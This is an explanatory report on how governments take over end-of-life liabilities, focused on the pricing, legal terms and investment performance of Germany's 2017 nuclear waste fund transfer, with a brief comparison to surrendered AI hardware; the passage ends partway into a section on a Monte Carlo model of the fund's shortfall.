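# Transferring End-of-Life Liabilities to the State, from Nuclear Waste to Surrendered AI Hardware

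## What does it mean to transfer an end-of-life liability to the state?

An end-of-life liability is a legal duty to pay for dismantling, storage, monitoring or disposal after an asset goes out of use. Many industries have such duties, including mining and offshore oil. Nuclear power is the hard case because a plant earns money for several decades, but its owner must still dismantle it, guard the spent fuel and pay for underground disposal of the waste long after it stops selling electricity. Irrek (2019), in *Financing Nuclear Decommissioning*, gives 15 to 20 years for dismantling that starts soon after shutdown. Owners who wait for the radioactivity to decay may not start for 20 to 100 years, and final disposal can come later still. The money has to come from the plant's operating years, and the company that collected it may no longer exist when the last bills are due.

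Companies can also run into financial trouble sooner than expected. Falling wholesale electricity prices caused severe losses at Germany's large utilities before 2017. In Sweden, owners decided in 2015 to shut down several reactors because they were unprofitable, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Ensuring the Adequacy of Funding Arrangements for Decommissioning and Radioactive Waste Management* (2021), a study of twelve national systems. A reactor that closes early leaves much of the same bill, with fewer years of revenue to cover it. Some governments have responded with a liability transfer, in which the state takes over an end-of-life duty, usually for a payment. Germany made one in 2017, and Belgium agreed on another in December 2023.

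### The waste and the wait for a repository

The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2011/70/Euratom* (2011) treats radioactive material as waste when nobody foresees a further use for it and a regulator controls it as waste. Spent fuel, which operators have permanently removed from a reactor, can be either waste or a resource, and countries that reprocess it regard it as a resource. Spent fuel and other high-level wastes emit radiation for thousands of years, and their costs are the hardest to predict.

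Decommissioning means dismantling the closed plant. The waste is handled separately. It goes first into interim storage, in guarded buildings, until a permanent site opens, and then to final disposal. Under the directive, storage becomes disposal when nobody intends to retrieve the material. The plan for the most dangerous waste is to put it in a deep geological repository. The UK government's *Waste Transfer Pricing Methodology* (2011) describes this as isolating the waste inside suitable rock, behind several barriers, so that no harmful quantity of radioactivity ever reaches the surface.

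Building a geological repository takes decades, and engineering is only part of the reason. Authorities must find suitable rock, choose a design and packaging, decide whether later generations should be able to retrieve the waste, and win consent for a site that few places want. By 2021 Finland had begun construction, but most of the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's member countries had not yet chosen a location. Plant operators did not control the timing in any of these countries. Operators must therefore pay for disposal, but others decide how much they owe and when.

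Decommissioning looks much more like ordinary industrial work than managing high-level waste does. Only 16 of the 192 reactors shut down worldwide by April 2021 had been fully decommissioned, but the goal is clear, the methods are maturing, and American firms already trade decommissioning liabilities among themselves. For that reason, the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency would leave decommissioning with the companies and sees a case for moving responsibility for high-level waste to governments.

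### Task, bill and risk

An end-of-life liability has three parts: the physical task, the duty to pay for it, and the risk that it will cost more than estimated. An operator that hires a contractor to store its waste at cost transfers the task but keeps the duty to pay and the risk. If the contractor agrees to a fixed price, it also takes on some of the risk for as long as it stays solvent.

A state can unintentionally take on the duty and the payment without taking the waste itself. In the United States, the federal government took over the duty to manage spent fuel in return for a fee. It never opened a repository, so the utilities that paid the fee still hold the fuel at their own sites, and several have sued successfully for compensation.

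The risk of cost overruns is the hardest part to foresee, and overruns can be far larger than the original bill. Between 1967 and 1978, 125,787 drums and packages of low- and intermediate-level waste went into Asse II, a German salt mine serving as a test repository. Groundwater now flows in, and the authorities plan to bring the waste back up. Irrek reports that the disposal fees came to about €8.25 million, while estimates for the retrieval run from €4 billion to €6 billion, some 500 to 700 times as much. The fees had looked like full payment. Asse is an extreme case, because it operated under mining law and nobody had shown that it was safe for the long term before the waste arrived.

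### Four arrangements, from least to most risk for the state

In the simplest arrangement, the operator keeps both the liability and the assets meant to cover it. It records a sum for the future cost in its accounts, called a provision, but need not hold that sum in cash. The matching assets may be power stations or loans to a parent company, which can lose their value in the same downturn that bankrupts the operator. In the early 2000s, nearly half of the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's member countries let operators hold the money among their own assets, but the practice has since become less common. The state pays nothing unless the operator fails, and then it may have to pay for most of the work.

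Alternatively, as in Switzerland, the operator pays into a separate fund and must top it up if the money runs short. swissnuclear's *Kostentragungskaskade bei der Stilllegung und Entsorgung* (2023), the Swiss industry body's account of the rules, describes two legally independent funds. Operators pay into their own accounts in these funds over an assumed operating life of 50 years. Each operator stays fully responsible until the work is complete, whatever the funds hold. If an operator fails, the other operators become collectively liable, and the federal government can step in after them if parliament agrees. When a company goes bankrupt, the money it paid into a separate fund remains, but its obligation to top up the fund is lost unless someone else is liable for it.

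A cap moves more risk to the state, because the operator pays for its waste only up to a ceiling and the state pays anything beyond. The UK government adopted this model for new power stations. It sets the ceiling at the outset, at a level it is very confident the real cost will stay under, and charges a fee for the small chance that it is wrong. Belgium's deal also caps what the producers owe for their waste, in exchange for a lump sum of €15 billion, according to the European Commission's *State aid SA.106107 (2024/N)* (2024).

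In the most complete form of transfer, the operator makes one payment and owes nothing more for the liability it hands over. In Germany, the Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Neuordnung der Verantwortung in der kerntechnischen Entsorgung* (2017), a law on responsibility for nuclear waste, set up a public fund, and the operators paid about €24 billion into it. Under the government's bill, an operator that added a risk premium of 35.47% could end its duty to top up the fund. The release covered only storage and disposal. The companies still had to dismantle the plants and package the waste at their own expense.

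Real arrangements can fall between these categories. Slovenia's operator pays a levy that discharges it from liability for the waste, but the authorities periodically reassess the levy. The ranking also obscures a tradeoff. When a company pays once and leaves, the state accepts every future cost overrun, but it no longer depends on that company surviving for another half-century. Supporters of the German deal made a similar argument, that a certain sum now was better than a larger claim on a firm that might not be able to pay.

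### How the price works

A state that takes over decades of bills for one payment has to turn them into a single figure. The basic formula is:

**price = (1 + risk premium) × the sum, over all years t, of [cost in year t ÷ (1 + discount rate)^t]**

The base amount is the value today of all the expected costs. The discount rate is the yearly rate used to convert future costs into today's value, and it should match the return the money will earn until it is spent. The risk premium is a percentage added to the base amount in case costs rise or returns fall short. The UK government's scheme also requires a price above the expected cost, so that taxpayers are compensated for carrying the risk.

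If a cost of 100 is due in 50 years, a payment of about 23 today will cover it at 3% a year, because money grows about 4.4-fold in that time. At 5%, money grows about 11.5-fold, so a payment of about 9 is enough. Raising the rate by two percentage points cuts the payment by more than half, even though the work is the same.

A premium of 35%, close to the German figure, raises the price from 23 to 31 at an assumed return of 3%. Over 50 years, that premium would be used up if the fund earned about 2.4% a year instead of 3%, leaving nothing for higher costs. If the fund earned 2%, the state would have needed 37.

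Delaying a repository makes it look cheaper, because at a 5% discount rate a cost of 100 due in 80 years is worth only 2 today. But each year of delay also adds a year of guarded storage, and construction costs may rise in the meantime.

The rate must also match the way the costs are expressed. If the estimate is in today's prices, the rate should be real, meaning that inflation has been subtracted, and nuclear costs may rise faster than prices in general. European governments have disagreed widely on the rate. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency reproduces 2016 figures that allow for nuclear cost inflation and give real rates of 2.6% in France and minus 0.9% in Slovakia. In the 50-year example, the French rate gives a payment of 28 and the Slovak rate gives 157, which is more than the cost itself because the money loses value each year. The agency found no clear pattern in the rates and called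 them to some degree arbitrary. Finland avoids choosing a rate by not discounting future liabilities.

If the operator has to top up the fund, a wrong guess about the discount rate can be corrected later. Switzerland reconsiders its cost estimates every five years, and reviews there and in Belgium have forced utilities to add billions of euros in provisions. A final price rules out such corrections. Suppose the state accepts 9 on the assumption of a 5% return and the fund then earns 3%. After 50 years it holds about 38 against a bill of 100, and taxpayers owe the other 62. If the assumed rate was too low, the company has overpaid and the state keeps the difference. Negotiating a final price therefore largely means negotiating the discount rate, even when the public debate is about the cost of tunnels and casks. The UK government postponed setting the final price until it knows more about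 the cost.

### Who ought to pay

The usual answer to who should pay for managing waste is whoever produced it. This is the polluter-pays principle, which the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, first set out in 1972. The economic argument is that people buy too much of a product when its price leaves out the clean-up, because it looks cheaper than it is. Irrek adds that it is fairer for the people who used the electricity to pay for what it left behind than for later generations to do so.

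The 2011 directive makes the principle binding on EU members. Under Article 4(3)(e), national policies must ensure that the costs of managing spent fuel and radioactive waste "shall be borne by those who generated those materials". Article 4(1) gives each member state "ultimate responsibility" for managing the waste generated on its territory. So the operator must pay, but the state must make sure the work is done, and has to deal with the waste itself if the operator goes bankrupt. The state therefore already faces a possible claim before any liability transfer. The transfer makes that claim certain and brings in money to meet it.

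Sources disagree about whether that respects the principle. Irrek considers the German transfer a severe violation because the companies no longer bear any cost above the lump sum. He also concedes that no funding scheme can apply the principle completely, since problems may appear centuries after a repository closes. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency reads the principle more loosely. It argues that the principle exists to make the party that controls a cost also bear it, and that the government controls the cost of high-level waste because it picks the site, the technology and the date. On this reading, a transfer keeps to the spirit of the principle, provided the operators' money moves with the liability and covers any likely shortfall.

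The agency's argument is a good reason for the state to make the decisions, but a weaker reason to release the company. The agency suggests that after a transfer, taxpayers carry only the risks that come from later decisions. That is true only if the transfer price was right at signing. If the estimate was already too low, taxpayers also cover the shortfall, which no later government decision caused. Whether the polluter has paid therefore depends on the base amount, the discount rate and the premium.

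The same problem would arise if governments agreed to take AI chips, the specialised processors that train and run AI models, out of use. Owners could be obliged to surrender their chips, and somebody would then have to store, monitor or destroy them. The owner's income from the chips would stop at the handover, but the duty might last as long as the agreement, and the company might close before it ended. Governments would also set the terms and the duration, so the company would again owe a bill it could not control. Chips differ from nuclear waste, however, because the waste is legally defined as material with no foreseen use, while surrendered chips would need guarding because they still work. Chips can also be shredded quickly, so the length of the liability would be largely a political choice.

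## How did Germany set the price of its 2017 transfer?

Germany based the price of its transfer on the operators' own accounts. At the end of 2014, the four nuclear companies, E.ON, RWE, EnBW and Vattenfall, had recorded €38.3 billion in provisions for everything that follows a plant's closure. About €17 billion of that was for storing and disposing of waste. The state carried this part forward to 2017, made the companies pay it in cash, and offered to release them from any later costs if they paid a further 35.47%.

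### Provisions with no money set apart

After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany decided to close its last reactors by the end of 2022. This made the quantity of waste easier to predict but left the companies fewer years to earn the money to pay for it. Renewable power and surplus generating capacity were also hurting the companies' finances. The bill behind the 2017 law, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Neuordnung der Verantwortung in der kerntechnischen Entsorgung* (2016), starts from these changes.

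According to Clean Energy Wire's *Securing utility payments for the nuclear clean-up*, the companies had invested the €38.3 billion in assets such as power stations, whose value was uncertain, rather than holding it in a separate cash fund. The provisions also varied between companies in ways that outsiders could not explain. Bettina Meyer of the research group FÖS calculated that RWE had put aside €1,300 per kilowatt of nuclear capacity and Vattenfall €2,000. Germany's federal audit office had complained in 2011 that the government lacked the expertise to judge whether the provisions were enough.

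In 2015 the stock market valued RWE at €7 billion and E.ON at €17 billion, Clean Energy Wire noted shortly before the official audit of the provisions came out. Share prices already reflect the provisions a company has recorded, so the firms did not have to cover those from their combined €24 billion, but any large increase in the bill would have reduced it.

Company law added another risk. Operating companies ran the reactors, and contracts within each corporate group committed the parent company to cover their debts, but the parent could end those contracts. Ludwigs explains in *Die Neuordnung der Verantwortung in der kerntechnischen Entsorgung* that a parent that did so, or that split off its nuclear business, would be free of the debts after at most five years. Vattenfall had ended such a contract in 2012. In November 2014 E.ON announced that it would move its conventional power stations,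 at first including the nuclear ones, into a new company, Uniper. Since the clean-up would last for most of the century, the state could have ended up with claims on companies that owned little besides closed reactors.

### What the 2015 stress test found

The economy ministry hired an auditing firm, Warth & Klein Grant Thornton, to check the provisions. Its October 2015 report, which became known as the stress test, covered costs up to 2099. The journalist Krueger objected in the weekly *Jungle World* that the waste would still need guarding in the next century, and that this would cost money.

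The auditors accepted the companies' bookkeeping. Ludwigs reports that they found the cost estimates traceable and complete but warned of considerable uncertainty. The estimates were high by international standards. World Nuclear News' *German decommissioning provisions in place, ministry confirms* puts the cost of dismantling a German reactor at €857 million, compared with €205 million to €542 million elsewhere. The auditors thought more efficient dismantling could save about €6 billion overall.

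The auditors' estimates of the obligations ranged from about €32.4 billion to €68.9 billion for the same physical work, depending on the discount rate and the growth in nuclear costs they assumed. Clean Energy Wire's *In the media* cites a Reuters report of a worst case in which the companies were almost €40 billion short, which implies obligations of roughly €78 billion. The ministry replied that the companies could pay because they had combined assets of about €83 billion. However, many of those assets were power stations with falling earnings.

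The operators' assumptions explain why the range was so wide. They expected general inflation of 1.6% a year, a further 1.97% a year of cost growth specific to nuclear work, and a return of 4.58% on the money set aside. Costs would therefore grow by about 3.6% a year, about one percentage point less than the return. Suppose a job that would cost 100 today is due in 50 years. On these assumptions, it will cost about 587, and the company needs to set aside 63 today to cover it. If the money earns 3% instead, the company needs to set aside 134, more than twice as much.

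Researchers at DIW Berlin, an economic research institute, thought the companies' discount rate was too high. DIW Berlin's *European climate protection goals can be reached without nuclear power* calculates that covering the expected costs up to 2099 would take €35 billion by 2024 at the companies' rate of 4.58%, but €82 billion at 1.5%, which the institute considered realistic given the low interest rates of the time. A related article, *Atomausstieg geht in die nächste Phase* (von Hirschhausen, Gerbaulet and colleagues, 2015), estimates that dismantling and disposal would cost at least €50 billion to €70 billion, but calls the available estimates unreliable.

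EnBW defended the operators' figures. It argued that interest and inflation are linked, and that the auditors' extreme cases combined very low interest with very fast cost growth for decades. This produced a negative real rate, which EnBW called unrealistic and said no sector had ever used. Its objection to the combination is sound, since high inflation and low interest rarely last together for long. Its claim about precedent is weaker, because Slovakia applied a negative real rate to its own nuclear costs. The two sides disagreed about investment returns over most of a century, which an audit of the companies' books could not settle.

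### The commission and the law that followed

On 14 October 2015, days after the stress test appeared, the government decided to set up the *Kommission zur Überprüfung der Finanzierung des Kernenergieausstiegs* (KFK), a commission on financing the nuclear exit. Its 19 members came from government, industry and civil society, and three politicians, Ole von Beust, Matthias Platzeck and Jürgen Trittin, co-chaired it. Its task was to find an arrangement that would let the companies meet their nuclear obligations in the long run. Clean Energy Wire describes its two aims as protecting taxpayers and securing the future of the four utilities. These aims conflict, because a larger payment protects taxpayers from the cost of waste but weakens the companies that still have to pay for dismantling.

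The KFK delivered a unanimous report on 27 April 2016. Its central idea was that whoever carries out a task should also be responsible for securing the money for it. Under German law, the federal government had to build the repositories for final disposal, but the plant operators paid for them. The KFK proposed that the state take over both storage and disposal, and that the companies pay into a public fund. World Nuclear News' *Proposal for financing German nuclear phase-out* puts the recommended payment at €23.3 billion.

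Von Hirschhausen and his colleagues had also called for a public fund a year earlier, but they wanted the companies to keep a top-up obligation for any costs the provisions did not cover. The KFK's plan let the companies end that obligation by paying a risk premium, so the size of the premium became very important.

The governing parties and the opposition Greens introduced the bill together on 29 November 2016, and parliament approved it by a large majority in December. The law is dated 27 January 2017 but took effect only on 16 June, after the European Commission had dealt with the question of state aid. The bill had required the government to examine by mid-2021 whether the law had achieved its aims or caused unwanted side effects, but the Bundestag narrowed this to a review of administrative efficiency by mid-2022. The fund must still calculate regularly whether it has enough money, but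 a shortfall cannot change the price for a company that has bought its release.

### What moved to the state

The table shows who did each task, and who paid for it, before and after the transfer.

| Task | Before the transfer | After the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Dismantling the plants | Operators do the work and pay | No change |
| Packaging the waste | Operators do the work and pay | No change |
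| Interim storage | Operators do the work and pay | A state company does the work and the fund pays |
| Finding a site for a repository, building and running it | The federal government does the work and operators pay | The federal government does the work and the fund pays |

For final disposal, the state took over only the duty to pay, while for interim storage it also became the custodian of the waste. It runs the interim stores through one company, BGZ, and handles final disposal through another, BGE. KENFO, the public fund that received the operators' money, reimburses the federal government each year for what both companies spend.

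The operators had to hand over their storage buildings free of charge. The first group passed to BGZ on 1 January 2019. It came from a list of 15 sites for spent fuel and reprocessing waste, 13 beside power plants and two central stores at Ahaus and Gorleben. A second group of 14 stores for other radioactive waste followed on 1 January 2020. At most sites the existing licences carried over to BGZ. Ahaus and Gorleben changed hands through a transfer of the companies that held the licences. BGZ could hire the previous operator to keep running a store for a few years. BGE received none of these buildings, because its work begins after interim storage.

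Responsibility for the waste itself passes in stages, and only when the waste meets acceptance criteria. Spent fuel must arrive in casks that meet the store's conditions, and the regulator must confirm that they do. For waste that gives off little heat, the federal disposal company must confirm that each package qualifies. Operators must supply full records, and they cannot hand over material clean enough for release from nuclear supervision, such as ordinary rubble. If an operator fails to package its waste properly, BGZ can set a deadline, then have the work done at the operator's expense.

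Who pays for a requirement also depends on its date. For low-heat waste, the law fixed the packaging standard at the rules in force when it took effect, apart from three checks that are possible only on delivery to the planned Konrad repository. If regulators tighten the rules later, the state pays the extra cost. For storage buildings, the fund became responsible for the cost of new safety requirements once the operator had paid into it, even while the operator still held the licence. For upgrades that were already necessary, an operator could recover only as much as it had paid into the fund for that purpose. The state thus took on the risk of future regulation, which it largely controls, while operators kept the cost of known defects.

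Operators are still responsible for dismantling their closed plants, and the law also requires them to do it without delay. It largely rules out sealing a reactor first to let the radioactivity decay.

### How the price reached €24.1 billion

Germany started with the €17.2 billion that the companies had recorded for storage and disposal at the end of 2014. Two years of interest at 4.58% would have raised this to about €18.8 billion, but the companies had paid some of the bills in the meantime. In January 2017 the law set the base amount at €17.389 billion and allowed the economy ministry to correct it once auditors had confirmed what the companies spent in 2015 and 2016. The ministry did so in June through the *Verordnung zur Änderung des Anhangs 2 des Entsorgungsfondsgesetzes* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2017), which added about €140 million.

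| Step | € billion |
|---|---|
| Provisions for storage and disposal, end of 2014 | 17.2 |
| Base amount in the January 2017 law | 17.389 |
| Corrected base amount, June 2017 | 17.530 |
| Risk premium of 35.47% | 6.217 |
| Base amount plus premium | 23.746 |
| Interest on the base amount, January to July 2017 | about 0.40 |
| Total before deductions | about 24.15 |

Interest on the base amount ran at 4.58% a year from 1 January 2017. Payment was due on 1 July, a Saturday, so the next working day was Monday 3 July. The two extra days would add only about €4 million in interest. Operators could deduct whatever they had spent on storage and disposal since January. KENFO says it received around €24.1 billion, which closely matches this reconstruction. The companies must have paid the premium, because the base amount and interest alone come to only about €17.9 billion.

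The law sets the price plant by plant. Base amounts run from €7.4 million for a small research reactor in Karlsruhe to €1.13 billion for the Emsland power station. EnBW was responsible for the Karlsruhe reactor and the plants at Obrigheim, Philippsburg and Neckarwestheim. Their amounts total about €4.8 billion with the premium. Totals for E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall are harder to calculate from the list because several other plants had more than one owner.

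The premium is stated to two decimal places, but it comes from dividing one rounded total by another, not from a risk model. A footnote in the June regulation gives the formula as 23.3 ÷ 17.2, minus 100%. The bill gives €23.3 billion as the cost of storage and disposal at the end of 2014 under commercial accounting rules, and €17.2 billion as the provisions that the companies had made for it. The €23.3 billion is also the total that the KFK recommended the companies pay, so the percentage follows from that recommendation. The same rate applied to every plant, regardless of its age or how predictable its waste was.

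DIW Berlin's figures allow a rough check on how much protection the premium bought. The gap between its €35 billion and its €82 billion is what one would expect if all the costs fell due about 28 years after payment. On that timing, the 35.47% premium is used up if the fund earns about 3.5% a year instead of 4.58%, even if costs exactly match the forecast. The real margin is probably thinner, because DIW's totals include dismantling, which comes before disposal. If the costs fall due after 40 years on average, the fund needs to earn about 3.8%. The stress test also included cases far beyond what the premium covers. Its figure of €68.9 billion is 80% above the recorded provisions, and its worst case is about double them. Although the payment ends the companies' liability, the bill says only that the base amount and premium together can be expected to cover the costs "expected so far".

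### The premium as the price of release

Every operator had to pay the base amount. Once it paid, the duty to pay for final disposal passed to the fund, and the operator could begin handing over its waste. The €6.2 billion premium was optional, and paying it released operators from the top-up obligation.

If the fund seemed likely to run out of money within ten years, a federal office would demand a top-up from every operator that had not paid its premium in full. Each would owe a share of the gap equal to its share of the total premium. If the fund expected to be €5 billion short, an operator that had left a fifth of all premiums unpaid would owe €1 billion. The bill had only required a payment "to the necessary extent". Under the final version, a company that stayed in would not have to cover the share of those that had left, but there was no ceiling on the amount it could owe.

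Operators could pay the premium at any time until the end of 2022, with interest at 4.58% a year. If all of them had waited until the last day, the total price would have risen from €6.2 billion to about €7.8 billion. The risk of a top-up demand in those first years was small, since the fund was due to start with more than €17 billion and paid out only €3.6 billion up to 2023. Even so, a company that could borrow cheaply had little reason to wait, because 4.58% was well above the market interest rates that DIW Berlin described.

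The law also let operators pay the combined base amount and premium in instalments. The first instalment had to be at least 20% of the total, and the last was due by the end of 2026, again with interest of at least 4.58%. Operators had to provide security, and the federal office could demand the remaining instalments early if the fund was about to run short. Paying the first instalment transferred the liability to the state and suspended the top-up obligation. This option seems to have mattered little, since Clean Energy Wire reports that the companies had to complete their payments by early July 2017.

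The companies' decision to pay does not show that the premium was too low. Investors find it hard to value an open-ended obligation that lasts until a repository closes, and a company may pay more than the expected cost to be rid of it. But the companies knew their waste and their cost estimates better than the government did, and they had argued in public that the pessimistic scenarios were unrealistic. If they had fully believed that, they could have kept the top-up obligation and saved €6.2 billion.

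The transfer was equally final for the state. The fund may not borrow, and after a short-term start-up loan in 2017, the federal government may not pay into it from its budget. If the money runs out, the fund closes and the federal government pays the remaining bills. Any money left when the work is complete also goes to the federal government.

### The contract and the lawsuits

The companies paid €24 billion for their release and wanted to be sure that a later parliamentary majority would not ask for more. They had reason to worry, because a parliament can change its own laws and Germany had reversed its nuclear policy in 2011. On 26 June 2017 the government therefore signed a contract with the operators and their parent companies. The law allowed the contract to cover the payment duties as they stood when the law took effect, so that later amendments would not automatically alter the deal.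 The economy ministry said the contract gave the companies "long-term legal certainty". Ludwigs writes that the companies intended it to protect them from another change of policy, but he leaves open how much protection it offers.

In return, the state wanted an end to litigation, and parliament authorised the ministry to agree on the withdrawal of pending lawsuits and waivers of future ones. Disposal costs had been one source of conflict. A 2013 law made the holders of highly radioactive waste pay for a new search for a repository site. Ludwigs cites an estimate that the operators had already spent €1.8 billion on the older site at Gorleben, and legal scholars disagreed about whether the government could charge them for alternatives. After the transfer, the fund paid for the search, so the companies no longer had a financial reason to contest it.

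### Why the parent companies remain liable

The companies kept their provisions for dismantling and packaging, about €21 billion at the end of 2014, in their own accounts. The 2017 payment did not protect this money, and it took a large amount of cash from the companies. Parliament addressed the risk to the remaining money by changing the rules on who is liable.

The government had published a first draft of the law in November 2015. The economy minister, Sigmar Gabriel, called it the "parents are liable for their children" law. Critics said that it broke, on mere suspicion, with a basic principle of company law, under which a company answers for its debts only with its own assets, and that it violated constitutional rights to property and to freedom of occupation. Others replied that the principle is ordinary law, which parliament may change, and that the burden was proportionate. Ludwigs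 notes that the 2017 version softened the conflict because a company could now end its liability for storage and disposal by paying the premium.

The parent remains liable for everything else. This applies to any company that owns at least half of an operator, holds at least half of the votes or otherwise controls it. If the operator cannot or will not pay for dismantling or packaging, the authorities can collect from the parent as they would from a guarantor. Selling or spinning off the operator after 1 June 2016 does not end this liability. The date matters because E.ON's shareholders approved the Uniper split later that month. The liability ends when the operator's obligations are settled, or at the latest when all its waste is in a federal repository and the repository is closed.

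A separate part of the law requires operators to report every year on their provisions for these remaining tasks and on the cash that will be available to pay for them. In its report for 2024, EnBW (2025) still lists treating and packaging waste among its tasks, and it states the discount rate and cost growth it assumes. The operators may still invest the money as they choose, and a parent company's guarantee is only as good as the parent's ability to pay. The state therefore remains exposed to the risk that any of the four companies becomes insolvent before dismantling is finished.

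## Has Germany's payment proved large enough?

Nobody can know yet, because the largest bills will arrive only when Germany builds a repository for its high-level waste. The evidence so far suggests the payment was too small. At the end of 2025, KENFO still held more than the €24.1 billion it had received, even after paying out about €5.2 billion. But it had earned roughly 3.2% a year, below the 4.58% Germany assumed when it set the price, and the repository is at least 15 years behind schedule. According to the most detailed outside model of the fund, it would need to earn about 6% a year.

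### How the fund invests and pays

The federal government pays for storage and disposal from its own budget, and the environment ministry then bills KENFO for the power plants' share. The ministry's latest cost report, *Bericht über Kosten und Finanzierung der Entsorgung bestrahlter Brennelemente und radioaktiver Abfälle* (2025), puts that share at 64.4% for the Konrad repository and 96.5% for a repository that can take high-level waste. Research centres, industry and medicine account for most of the rest. KENFO also pays for the interim stores that BGZ runs, which have a budget of €2.51 billion for 2026 to 2030, or about €500 million a year. KENFO pays nothing towards the Asse mine, which cost the federal government about €2 billion between 2009 and 2024.

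In 2025 KENFO reimbursed €823 million, about 3% of its assets, according to Universal Asset Owners' *KENFO's 29% Private Markets Target Faces a €2.8 Billion Liquidity Test* (2026), which draws on the fund's annual report. The fund pays these bills from investment income and asset sales, and has so far paid on time.

KENFO plans to hold roughly 32% of its money in equities, 38% in bonds and 30% in unlisted assets, including infrastructure, private equity, private loans and property, which tend to be slow to sell. Unlisted assets made up only 14.3% at the end of 2025, and the fund wants to reach 29% by 2028. Geschwill (2026), in *Kenfo fährt Rekordergebnis ein*, reports that equities are well above their target for now and that the infrastructure share is due to double.

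This shift also creates a risk. KENFO has promised outside managers a further €2.8 billion, and the managers decide when to ask for it. If they ask during a market slump, when the ministry's yearly bill is also due, the fund may have to sell shares and bonds at low prices, because it is not allowed to borrow. KENFO keeps the promised money in liquid investments with a similar level of risk until the managers call for it, so the money is available but its value could fall.

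KENFO's target return is the average yearly return it needs to cover projected disposal costs up to 2099. The target therefore includes no safety margin, and it rises when cost estimates rise or investments lose value. *Delays and Deferrals in Nuclear Waste Disposal* (Awawda and Wimmers, 2024) reports that the target started at 3.7% and reached 4.11% in 2024. The latest annual report puts it at 3.97%.

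### What the fund has earned since 2017

The fund's returns have varied widely. In 2022 it lost 12.2%, or more than €3 billion according to FU Berlin (2023). It then gained 11.1% in 2023, 9.4% in 2024 and 6.2% in 2025. Its compound return over those four years was about 3.2% a year. In the first half of 2026 it gained 7.9%, which brought its assets to about €28 billion.

Heinz-J. Bontrup of the Westphalian Energy Institute is much more pessimistic. According to idw's *KENFO-Fonds* (2026), a press release about his study of the fund's accounts for 2017 to 2025, KENFO earned about €2.37 billion from its investments, or €2.01 billion after expenses, and paid out about €5.2 billion, leaving a deficit of €3.19 billion. He calculates that the fund's capital earned an average of only 1% a year and concludes that the money will probably not last until 2099. He made a similar criticism at a parliamentary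 hearing in 2016.

The fund's market value does not support the 1% figure. KENFO received €24.1 billion, paid out €5.2 billion and had investments worth €25.6 billion at the end of 2025, so it gained about €6.7 billion. That is nearly three times the investment income Bontrup counts. Bontrup's figure is lower because booked income excludes gains on assets the fund still holds. Booked results can also rise when market returns fall. Geschwill reports that KENFO's annual result rose by 65.6% in 2025, although its market return fell from 9.4% to 6.2%.

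The fund is supposed to use up its capital by the end of the century, so payouts that exceed income are also not a problem in themselves. Bontrup notes that the DAX, an index of large German companies, mostly did better than KENFO, but the comparison is weak because a fund that has to pay a large bill every year cannot safely hold only shares.

Even so, the market figures are not reassuring. A gain of €6.7 billion, with payouts spread over eight and a half years, is about 3.2% a year. The same calculation up to mid-2026 gives about 3.9%, so one good half-year lifted the average above the original 3.7% target. Part of the weakness dates from the fund's first years, when it held a lot of cash and interest rates were negative. Börsen-Zeitung's *No reason to be afraid of the capital markets* argues that this still drags down an otherwise solid record. Nine years is also a short period for a fund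 that must last until 2099. But the average is below 4.58% on either date, and returns missed early on cannot compound later.

### A repository several decades late

German law set 2031 as the target year for choosing a site for high-level waste. The expert commission that prepared the search had already found in 2016 that this was not achievable. Politicians kept the date as an incentive to avoid delay, but many people took it as a realistic forecast. In 2022 BGE, the state disposal company, said it expected a decision between 2046 and 2068. A 2024 study for BASE, the federal nuclear waste regulator, put the earliest date at 2074.

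The law divides the search into three phases, and parliament must approve the result of each one before the next can start. BGE began with the whole country and in 2020 identified large areas with potentially suitable rock. It plans to propose a smaller number of regions at the end of 2027. Exploring these from the surface should take 10 to 12 years. Exploring the best sites underground would take another 5 to 6 years with boreholes, or 12 to 23 years if BGE has to dig exploratory mines. These steps would lead to a decision between about 2043 and 2063, though lawsuits and political disputes could easily delay it.

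Awawda and Wimmers cite an estimate that licensing and construction could take another 30 to 60 years after a site is chosen. But the 2015 audit of the operators' provisions assumed that the repository would already be closed in 2098.

In the meantime, the spent fuel has to stay in interim storage. The casks are licensed for 40 years, and the first licences expire in the early 2030s. Extending them would require new safety approvals. If the casks need replacing, Awawda and Wimmers assume a cost of €2 million each, so 1,000 casks would cost €2 billion. Germany also has no shielded facility large enough to move fuel from one cask to another, and would have to build one. Running the interim stores also costs about €310 million a year, according to the Bundesumweltministerium.

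### Why waiting does not shrink the bill

A delay also gives the fund more time to grow, but this helps only if the fund grows faster than the cost of the work. The 2017 price was based on an assumed cost increase of about 3.6% a year.

Suppose parliament chooses a site in 2058 instead of 2031 and construction starts 27 years later than planned. If the fund earns 4.58%, each euro saved will pay for 29% more construction work than on the original date. If it earns 3.7%, the original target return, each euro will pay for less than 3% more, because construction costs will rise almost as fast as the fund grows. The country will also have to pay for 27 more years of storage, which at €310 million a year comes to about €8 billion in today's prices.

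The same cancellation reduces checking the fund to simple addition. If the fund's rate of return equals the growth rate of costs, future bills need no discounting, and the fund has enough money only if its assets today cover the sum of all its future bills in today's prices.

| Item | € billion, today's prices |
|---|---|
| KENFO's assets, mid-2026 | 28 |
| Power plants' share of the remaining cost of Konrad | 5 |
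| Interim storage, if the stores empty between 2045 and 2075 | 11 |
| Left for the high-level waste repository | 12 |
| Extra storage after a 27-year delay | 8 |
| Left for the high-level waste repository after the delay | 4 |

The Konrad and storage figures use the ministry's current estimates, and the emptying dates come from the official timetable for a site decision in 2031. The storage figure is probably somewhat high, because BGZ will need fewer buildings once Konrad accepts the low-heat waste. But the table leaves out the cost of new casks and almost €1 billion that BGZ plans to invest in its stores by 2030.

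Both €12 billion and €4 billion look small for finding a site and then building, running and closing a repository. The ministry expects Konrad, which uses an existing mine and will take waste that is much less dangerous, to cost at least €13 billion. It gives no comparable figure for high-level waste and considers it impossible to reliably estimate the cost of even the search. An early figure of about €2 billion for the search came from the wording of the draft law, not from a project plan.

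### A model of the shortfall

Awawda and Wimmers tested the fund in much more detail using a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs the same calculation many times with randomly chosen inputs to show the range of possible results. Wimmers also works at DIW Berlin, whose researchers criticised the operators' discount rate in 2015.

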